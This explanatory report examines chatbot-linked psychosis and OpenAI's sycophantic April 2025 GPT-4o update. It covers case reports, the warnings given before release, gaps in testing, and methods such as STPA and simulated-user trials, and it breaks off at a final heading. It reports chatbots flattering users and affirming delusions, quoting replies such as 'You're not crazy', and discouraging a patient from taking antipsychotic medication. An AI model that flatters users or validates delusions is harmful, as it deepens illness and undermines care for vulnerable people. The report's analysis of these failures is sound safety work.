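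She began using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She wanted to know, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night, pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

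Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Three months later the delusions returned, and she spent three more days in the hospital. The table compares the two episodes.

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Recent loss of sleep | Yes, after being on call | Yes, after air travel |
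| Stimulant and antidepressant | Yes | Yes, after a break |
| Antipsychotic medication | Not yet prescribed | Stopped after she left the hospital |
| Extensive chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Chatbot encouraged the delusion | Yes | Largely not |

Doctors sometimes investigate a suspected side effect by stopping a drug, seeing whether the patient recovers, and then restarting it. Ms. A's history resembles such a test, but her loss of sleep, the stimulant and the chatbot were all present before each episode, so the pattern can't show which of them mattered.

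The chatbot's encouragement differed between the episodes. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", yet she became deluded again. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that chatbot use coincides with psychosis more than it causes it. But a first episode may make a second more likely, and she already had the belief about her brother to return to. Her relapse therefore doesn't show that she would have had the first episode without ChatGPT.

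Sleep loss is a rival explanation for Ms. A's psychosis, but the chatbot may have caused some of that sleep loss. She was already short of sleep when she opened ChatGPT, and she then spent a second night awake talking to it. If that night helped bring on her psychosis, the chatbot may have contributed by keeping her up. Even a chatbot that challenged every delusion could have had the same effect if it was just as absorbing.

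Ms. A's chat logs are better evidence about the content of her delusion than about why she became psychotic. The idea that her brother had left behind a digital version of himself came from her, and ChatGPT made it sound possible. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions form. But nobody can tell from the logs whether she would have become psychotic that week anyway, perhaps with a different delusion.

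### A man who had taken drugs

The other causes are even more prominent in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked intensively with GPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

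He gave his doctors a transcript that starts after the drug use and ends when he was in the emergency department. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it suggested that wanting care was a sign of strength, since people with mania usually lack insight. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not quitting his job without a plan.

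Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and can't determine how much, if at all, the chatbot contributed. The patient's recovery doesn't identify the cause, because he stopped taking drugs, began sleeping again, took medication and lost access to ChatGPT at around the same time. Drugs also complicate a case that Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe as AI psychosis co-occurring with substance-induced psychosis.

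A chatbot can do harm during an illness it did not start. In the emergency department, doctors prescribed the man olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused, citing its advice. This harm is easier to trace to the chatbot than the psychosis is, but the evidence is mixed. He accepted olanzapine once he was on the ward. Weeks later, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, he declined it again, so he may have been reluctant even without the chatbot's advice.

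The chatbot told both the man in London and Ms. A in California that they were not crazy, and that they were at or near the "edge" of something. This suggests that GPT-4o tended to answer this way, which is a flaw in the model that testers could find without a patient. The repetition also fits Downer's account of accidents better than Perrow's. But two published cases are a tiny sample, and doctors tend to write up the most remarkable ones.

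### Machines in older delusions

The argument that chatbots reveal an existing vulnerability to psychosis draws on a long history of delusions about technology, which Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) review in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" powered by magnetically charged gases was controlling him. In 1919 Victor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts, movements and sensations on mysterious "influencing machines" that used the most advanced technology of the day.

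In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after people acquired radio and television. At an American outpatient program between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year. Some patients have had delusions about the internet without ever using it, much like the Vanderbilt patients with no recorded chatbot use.

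Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, conclude that people who are already psychotic build whatever technology surrounds them into their beliefs, and that chatbots continue this pattern.

The historical studies support only part of this argument. Researchers started with people who were already ill and examined what their delusions were about. The results show that a technology can change the content of delusions, but they don't show whether it also makes more people ill, because the studies did not compare people who had radios with similar people who did not. Bokhari and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who expects old themes to reappear in new forms can interpret any new delusion as confirmation. They suggest that researchers predict in advance which themes will appear with which technologies.

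Radio and television also never answered their listeners. Torous can truthfully tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot "really does talk to you". A patient who believes that ChatGPT sent them a personal message is right, even if they are wrong about what it means. Carlbring and Andersson accept this difference. They still consider the illness familiar, but think a chatbot's ability to converse may change the risk by making it easier to go along with a delusion.

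The themes of the delusions offer a possible test. If chatbots merely replaced the air loom as a subject of delusions, patients should mostly believe that chatbots are spying on them or controlling them. If flattery shaped the delusions, patients should more often believe that they are geniuses or have a special mission. Bokhari and colleagues report that persecution predominates in the older literature on technology, while Au Yeung and colleagues note that grandiose delusions are more common in reported cases linked to heavy chatbot use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who fear AI may avoid chatbots and journalists may prefer to report grandiose delusions.

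Before chatbots, doctors had already connected the internet with psychosis in people who had seemed well. In 2011 an Israeli team described three patients with no psychiatric history who developed psychosis related to the internet. All three were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and had little experience with technology. If the internet contributed to their illness, psychosis triggered by a technology would be a kind of failure that chatbots inherited.

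### Which came first?

Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis rather than a cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who helped write the report on Ms. A, gives the example of a patient who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may sleep less, talk more and want someone to listen in the middle of the night, which could lead them to use chatbots heavily.

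Early psychosis also gives people a reason to consult a chatbot. According to Diel and colleagues, people having a first episode often use search engines to look up their delusional perceptions, and a chatbot can replace the search engine. This could explain why first episodes were so common among the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, even if the chatbots did not make anyone worse. It fits equally well with Sheffield's view that bad answers do the most harm to the people who most want answers.

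Cause and effect may run both ways in the same person. Someone who feels that strangers are watching them may ask a chatbot about it, become more frightened by its reply, and ask again. To learn where this began, a doctor would need dated chat logs and a reliable date for the first symptoms. Sarma's group is inviting patients to share their logs so it can compare the logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health. Dating the symptoms will probably be harder than getting the logs, because psychosis often develops gradually and relatives may recognize the first signs only in hindsight.

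As with Replika's update, a change that users did not choose would give clearer evidence. If psychiatric admissions among existing users rose or fell just after a company replaced a model, reverse causation would be an unlikely explanation.

### Why worsening an illness counts as harm

The Vanderbilt raters rarely judged chatbots to be catalysts, but a chatbot that worsens an existing illness still causes harm, just as smoke harms a patient with asthma when it sets off an attack. If the raters were right, chatbots created at least part of the harm for 21 of the 28 patients (the 18 amplifier cases and the three catalyst cases).

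Psychiatrists don't usually expect psychosis to have a single cause. Michigan Medicine's chair of psychiatry explains in *AI and psychosis* that it can often start after a triggering event, such as a strong drug or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. The vulnerability and the trigger can both be necessary, so a patient's family history of schizophrenia is not evidence that the chatbot was harmless.

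Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. Those effects could be serious, because a person who would have recovered in two weeks might instead be ill for two months and lose a job, or might refuse treatment early in the illness, while still well enough to benefit from it.

The definition of a created failure covers only harm that comes from sustained interaction with the chatbot. Without that limit, the idea could be too broad, since almost any stressful event can worsen psychosis, and even an argument with a landlord might. The definition leaves open whether the company is to blame.

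More seriously, the amplifier label may be wrong. Untreated psychosis often gets worse on its own, so a patient who deteriorates during weeks of heavy chatbot use might have deteriorated anyway. To check, researchers could follow people from the first signs of psychosis, record their chatbot use and symptoms every week, and compare the length and severity of episodes in patients who differ mainly in chatbot use. A stronger test would be to ask a random subset to stop using chatbots during an episode, provided all patients received the usual treatment.

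## Warnings before release and what the tests missed

Published warnings, company statements, news reports and court filings partly show what chatbot companies knew before the patients fell ill, which patient records cannot show. Turner and Vaughan would expect warnings that organizations had overlooked or learned to tolerate, while Downer would expect a mistaken assumption that had seemed sound.

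Some warnings are too vague to act on. A developer can do much more with one that specifies the harm, how it would happen, who is at risk and roughly how often it will occur.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s. Many people consider it the first chatbot, but according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. The program searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. Using a script that imitated a psychotherapist, it could answer "Everybody hates me" with "Can you think of anyone in particular?"

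Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied the understanding that the program lacked. In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some of them that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in this because people who thought a computer understood them might also trust its judgment.

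That was a warning about over-reliance. He used stronger language ten years later in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The anonymous blog post *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* quotes his remark that very brief use of a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He probably meant the illusion of being understood, not psychosis. He also worried about computers more broadly, and *The Limits of Computation* quotes him on powerlessness and people's alienation from one another. A developer would have had trouble turning any of these warnings into a test.

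### Warnings about language models

OpenAI encountered emotional dependence in 2020, about two years before it released ChatGPT, when the companion app Replika was using its language model. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One recalled distraught Replika users writing that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees debated the issue in memos and on Slack, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the reporters that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

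In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks from language models. One was that people would see conversational systems as human and then rely on them too much or use them unsafely. They did not mention delusions or emotional dependence in any of the 21 headings.

Another researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" the same year, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Developers therefore had a description of the problem and a way to measure it more than two years before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

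Østergaard's editorial of August 2023, on delusions in people prone to psychosis, was the most specific warning about illness. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, though the user knows it isn't one, and he suspected that this contradiction could feed delusions. He added that the mystery of how chatbots work leaves room for paranoia. In one of his invented examples, a person stays up all night with a chatbot and comes away with a plan to save the planet. But he did not propose flattery as a mechanism, so a developer who followed his reasoning might have made the chatbot seem less human and left its sycophancy alone.

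OpenAI published its own warning in August 2024, in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-4o. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it. OpenAI said such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also said a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence, and it promised further study.

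| Warning | Harm | Mechanism | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1966 | Misplaced trust in computers | Illusion of understanding | Users in general |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | "Delusional thinking" | Brief use of a simple program | "Quite normal people" |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Over-reliance and unsafe use | Users see the system as human | Users in general |
| Østergaard, 2023 | Delusions | Confusion about what is replying | People prone to psychosis |
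| OpenAI, 2024 | Emotional reliance | Humanlike conversation, voice and memory | Users in general |

None of these warnings included an estimate of how often the harm would occur, though even a rare harm could affect many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If the same share applied to them, 25 million to 75 million would be prone to it. At an invented rate of one in 10,000, a chatbot would make 2,500 to 7,500 of those people ill.

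### How OpenAI tested the April 2025 update

OpenAI typically tries many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. Each of the changes in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later described four kinds of checks before a release:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
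| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, using prepared test sets | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
| Hands-on testing | How the model's behavior seemed to experienced staff | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| User trial (A/B test) | Votes, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

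None of the formal tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but eight months after the system card it still had not made that work part of its release process.

The user trial also had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-up votes, then used those votes to help judge whether it was ready. If flattery wins votes, a more flattering model will do better in both the training and the trial. Boeing's fatigue test on the 737 had a similar weakness because it relied on the same assumption as the design.

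OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in the user trial. It released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Events moved quickly after that:

- **April 24–25:** OpenAI released the update to users over two days.
- **April 27:** Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
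- **April 28:** They began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **April 29:** The company published its first explanation.
- **May 2:** It published a longer one.

In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction but did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

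In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trial looked good. For some updates, volunteers could try the model and comment before release.

### Where other accounts differ

Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm most of this sequence, but their sources describe the testers' doubts as more specific. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if employees discussed the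 problem but nobody recorded it as a formal objection.

Four employees also recalled that people in the user trial were more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI says its trials measure usage, among other things, but the only reason it gives for the decision is that users liked the model, so it is unclear whether return visits counted in the update's favor.

The accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, as Perrow might expect, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the flattery to a single cause, the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could test these explanations by training versions of the model that each leave out one change and measuring their sycophancy.

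The most important disagreement is over whether the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The company described it as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The technology news site eWeek had also traced the problem to the March update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A study that compared users' health before and after the April withdrawal would therefore compare two sycophantic versions, and finding no improvement would be poor evidence that sycophancy was harmless.

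### What the lawsuits add

Allan Brooks, a businessman in Ontario, has sued over events in the weeks after the withdrawal. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for emails and work. In an amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that the product changed without warning and drew him into delusions in May 2025, although he had no history of mental illness. If the dates are right, his case fits the reporting that the restored version was still sycophantic. The complaint is one side's account, and it cannot show whether he would have become ill anyway.

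Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain what went wrong in April 2025. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about the April 2025 update.

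In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI, alleging that it had pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight.

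Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these complaints. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for material on sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, among other subjects. These documents could show whether employees discussed users' dependence as a risk or as a commercial aim.

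The plaintiffs mostly describe a company that knew the danger and accepted it for profit. Barkett and colleagues call this the "amoral calculator" model and contrast it with Vaughan's account, in which competent people sincerely believe they are acting safely. The public record of the April decision is closer to Vaughan's account, but much of that record comes from OpenAI.

### Neglected warnings or a false assumption?

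The events of spring 2025 fit Turner's theory in several ways. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The company's safety tests also focused on malicious users. This resembles the decoy problem that Turner found in his disaster inquiries, although Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails.

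There is less evidence for Vaughan's theory. OpenAI's return to the March version suggests that it tolerated some known sycophancy in exchange for other benefits. But one emergency decision does not show that standards declined gradually. To show that, an investigator would need the test results and release decisions for all of GPT-4o's updates.

Downer's theory points to the assumption that a model is safe in long use if it does well in short tests and users like it. Customer satisfaction is good evidence of quality for many products, but by April 2025 the assumption was no longer reasonable where flattery was concerned. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years, a competitor had a test for it, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it.

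The flattery was also easy to find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea "has potential". According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the model also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Deployment only revealed this flaw, since a few prompts could have exposed it before release.

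OpenAI has a better case that it could not have foreseen what flattery might do to someone over several weeks. None of the warnings in the table described a feedback loop between the chatbot's agreement and the user's certainty. So the company could have neglected a known flaw and still been honestly mistaken about its consequences.

Downer would expect developers to correct a false assumption once it had failed, and OpenAI corrected part of this one. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and challenged delusional thinking more often. But Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab helped compare the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. OpenAI seems to have recognized that users' approval was a poor measure of safety before it recognized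 the limits of short tests.

### When "we could not have known" is a fair defense

A company can fairly claim ignorance of a harm if nobody had described it specifically enough to test for. OpenAI could not claim this about sycophancy in April 2025, or about emotional reliance after its own system card had described it. It had a stronger claim about psychosis in people with no known vulnerability, because Østergaard had written about people already prone to psychosis.

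Within days of the GPT-4o update, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported "outright delusions". After that, OpenAI could still argue that it did not know whether such replies made people ill, but it knew that users were receiving them. GPT-4o nevertheless remained ChatGPT's default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had experienced mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. Reporters looking for such cases cannot establish a rate, but that many cases would justify an investigation.

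It is hard to prove that OpenAI caused a particular person's illness, but that uncertainty does not excuse a company for failing to investigate, especially one that has records of the conversations.

Some critics claim that companies knew much earlier. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a coauthor argued that the danger should have been apparent to chatbots' creators "and probably was". They collected examples from news media, technology journalism and academic databases between November 2024 and July 2025, and called their evidence anecdotal. Their examples show what outsiders could have learned by mid-2025 but are weak evidence of what developers knew when they first released these products.

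People also disagree about whom to blame. The Brooks complaint first accuses ChatGPT of having "preyed upon" his vulnerabilities, then attributes the harm to decisions by OpenAI and Altman. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that blaming an AI system can shield the people who designed and released it, but they still think such blame is informative. Complaints that people don't understand how a system works may mean the company explained it badly, and complaints that they couldn't overrule it may mean the company gave it too much control. Moral outrage suggests that the company has violated a shared norm.

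Killoran and Park want investigators to use these reactions to find out who made which decisions and what obligations they had. For the April update, investigators would ask who weighed the testers' doubts against the user trial and who chose to restore the March version. Nobody can fully explain a language model's replies, but that is not much of an excuse. Killoran and Park point out that people in aviation and pharmaceuticals still hold individuals responsible for their decisions, even though they too can seldom trace every cause of a failure.

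OpenAI's later decisions deserve a stricter standard because it had already seen that rewarding what users like could produce flattery. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If OpenAI pursued this goal by making the chatbot more agreeable again, it could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

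### Judging old warnings fairly

People remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, which makes the accurate ones look more obvious than they were. The longer a list of warnings is, the more likely it is that at least one will come true. If each of the 21 risks listed by Weidinger and colleagues had an independent 10% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would happen was 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89%. They deserve credit for describing over-reliance and its mechanism, but a developer in 2021 could not have told which of the 21 risks would prove most serious.

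Some warnings also pointed to the wrong feature. OpenAI began studying emotional attachment because of GPT-4o's humanlike voice. Outside testers had told the voice "I'll miss you". But in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who used voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text, although one might reasonably have expected the opposite. By that measure, a company that had restricted only voice would have restricted the less risky format.

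Predictions about the scale of harm have been unreliable too. Torous expected to see many patients with AI psychosis at his clinic, but they never came. Frances and his coauthor saw "every reason to believe" that chatbot addiction would be extensive. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. That is a small share but more than a million people, so whether it confirms the prediction depends on what "extensive" means.

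Hindsight can also make the testers' doubts about the April update seem more decisive than they were. Judging how much weight OpenAI should have given them requires knowing how often testers had disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. As an invented example, if one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, only 31% of the updates they object to will be bad. Canceling an update because testers objected would then usually be a mistake. But delaying it for a few days to test it for sycophancy would do little harm compared with releasing a bad update to 500 million people.

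## Methods for finding such failures before release

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

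The dilemma can apply to chatbots even though a company can replace their software within hours. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. But when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, attached users protested, and the company brought it back within days. The engineering was still easy, but a model that causes emotional dependence is harder to remove, which is a reason to look for such dependence before release.

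Evidence also arrives late. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature by its commission on technology and science, describes a "pacing problem" in which companies release products faster than researchers can study them or lawmakers can regulate them. Companies add to the delay by keeping their data private.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct and to search for mistakes. Chatbot developers can do some of that searching before release and some while few people are using the product.

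### From product traits to possible harms

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a procedure for the kind of search that Virilio's thesis suggests:

1. Pick a trait that could plausibly do harm, drawing on real incidents, expert discussion or science fiction.
2. Collect examples of the trait causing trouble.
3. Trace its possible causes, such as training data, commercial incentives or short design cycles.
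4. Trace its possible harms, such as lower well-being or worse relationships with other people.
5. Compare the product with two alternatives: no companion at all, and a more responsibly designed one.

One of their traits is that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. In a post they quote, a Replika user realized that the companion's existence depended on the user continuing to talk to it, and worried about what would happen to it if they no longer could. One cause is that software doesn't age or move away. The harm is a sense of obligation that keeps someone using a product they might otherwise leave.

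Having the companion die could be a worse way to end the relationship, because children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died. But some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this might reduce distress. A developer could test this by closing some volunteers' accounts with such a story and others' with a plain notice, then comparing how guilty the two groups feel.

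The procedure requires few resources, and developers can use it before writing any code. The fifth step is especially useful because it matches the choice a developer faces. A companion might leave users better off than no companion would, but worse off than a slightly different design would.

Knox and colleagues present every link from cause to trait and from trait to harm as an untested hypothesis. They analyze four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly, but do not estimate how common or severe the harms are. A developer who can afford only two trials would therefore need another basis for choosing which of the eighteen traits to test.

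### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Some failures come from the way a product, its users and its company exchange information, even when each part works as intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) summarizes the theory behind it, in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain a machine. Each level sends instructions down and receives feedback from below. Accidents happen when nobody enforces a safety rule, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

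Suppose a company is about to release a companion chatbot that remembers its users. The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, here a user becoming seriously ill or acting on a delusion. They then draw a diagram of the system. Managers set goals for the developers, the developers train the model and write its instructions, and the chatbot talks to the user. The user's messages go back to the chatbot, while votes, complaints and usage figures go back to the company.

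Next, the analysts check each action the chatbot can take for four ways it could be unsafe. In this example, Paul, an invented user of an invented product, suspects that his neighbors are spying on him.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing something harmful | The chatbot affirms that the neighbors are spying |
| Leaving out something necessary | It never offers another explanation or suggests talking to someone |
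| Acting at the wrong time | It suggests help only after Paul has stopped sleeping |
| Stopping too soon or going on too long | It questions the belief on Monday but accepts it again on Tuesday |

The analysts then ask why the chatbot would affirm a false belief. Its memory profile might contain the line "Paul's neighbors have installed cameras to watch him". The profile doesn't record that Paul was unsure at first, that the chatbot suggested the cameras, or that he now writes at four in the morning. Each session starts with the belief treated as fact and no sign of how Paul's state has changed since the last one. The company is no better informed, because Paul gives the replies a thumbs-up.

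This analysis implies that the chatbot must not treat an unverified belief as true just because it is in memory, and that it must respond when a user's certainty or distress rises from one session to the next.

To test the constraints, developers could write ten sessions in which Paul becomes a little more certain and sleeps a little less each time. They would run the sequence 100 times with memory on and 100 times with it off. If the chatbot affirms the belief much more often with memory on, the profile is contributing to the failure. They would also need to test a second user, whose neighbor really has pointed a camera at her window and who has a letter from the police confirming it, because a chatbot that treats her as deluded also fails.

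STPA can expose this problem before anyone builds the product, even if no component would break. It doesn't give the probability of a loss, though, and analysts may share the designers' false assumptions. A team that thinks only single replies matter won't include what happens between sessions in its diagram. The method also comes from industries where operators can measure pressure or altitude. A chatbot can only infer a user's state from what the user types, so the missing feedback may be hard to supply.

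### Pre-mortems

The psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then each person reads one aloud in turn until the list is complete. The team revises the plan to deal with the most serious reasons. The exercise takes about an hour.

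In a pre-mortem for a chatbot, the leader might say, "It is a year after launch. Twelve users have gone to the hospital with delusions, and the newspapers have their transcripts. What happened?" People find it easier to voice doubts when their task is to explain a failure. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some testers thought the model felt slightly off. A pre-mortem might have prompted one of them to say that the model flattered people, which colleagues could have checked that afternoon.

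The exercise brings out what people in the room already suspect. It is better at finding Turner's neglected warnings than Downer's false assumptions, since nobody will question a belief that everyone there takes for granted. Inviting outsiders helps, because a psychiatrist would probably ask about sleep, and a moderator of a Replika forum would ask what happens when the company changes the companion.

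### Long tests with simulated users

A team can test for the failures it suspects by simulating users who have a vulnerability and a goal, letting them talk to the product over many sessions, and scoring the product's replies. The team can run thousands of these conversations without putting anyone at risk.

In earlier simulations, models that handled an open crisis well missed a gradual one, and some became worse as the conversation grew longer, so test scripts have to vary in pace and length. Developers should also test the finished product, with its memory and hidden instructions, and run each script several times.

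When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if 300 simulated conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Simulation is cheap enough for a developer to run 30,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to 0.01% if none failed.

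But the limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones. If real users are more persistent, or delusional in ways the scripts leave out, the failure rate could be far higher. Developers can check by comparing the simulated messages with logs from consenting users. Simulation also leaves out the user's half of the feedback loop, no matter how many conversations developers run.

### How many people a trial would need

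Trials with volunteers can find some of these failures before release. A company would randomly assign people to the new version, the current version or no chatbot, question them every week, and stop the trial if too many got worse. Such trials have detected small changes in attachment and loneliness, but rare harms are much harder to detect.

At Vanderbilt, 0.013% of mental health patients had AI psychosis in their records. If volunteers developed it at that rate, a trial would need about 23,000 people (3/0.00013, by the rule of three) for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and one case wouldn't show that the chatbot had caused it.

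To show cause, the trial must have enough cases to compare the groups. For two groups of equal size, the number of episodes needed is roughly:

episodes = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

Here R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If chatbots doubled the risk, R would be 2 and the trial would need about 65 episodes.

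The number of people then depends on how common psychosis is. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues estimated about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. The rate varies widely with age, place and method of counting, so the figures below are approximate. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| True effect of the chatbot | Episodes needed | Person-years needed |
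|---|---|---|
| Doubles the risk | 65 | 164,000 |
| Raises it by 50% | 191 | 570,000 |
| Raises it by 20% | 943 | 3.2 million |

In the first row, about 82,000 people would use the chatbot for a year and another 82,000 would not, with roughly 44 new cases in one group and 22 in the other. The four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants, or about 75 person-years. At the average rate, the expected number of cases among them is 0.02, or about one case in fifty such trials.

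Researchers could reduce these numbers by recruiting people already at high risk. If 10% of them would normally become psychotic within a year (an invented figure), a trial of about 440 people could detect a doubling of that rate. But no ethics committee should let researchers give a suspect chatbot to the people it is most likely to harm. It would be easier to defend recruiting high-risk people who already use chatbots and giving half of them a version designed to be safer.

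### What a trial can measure instead

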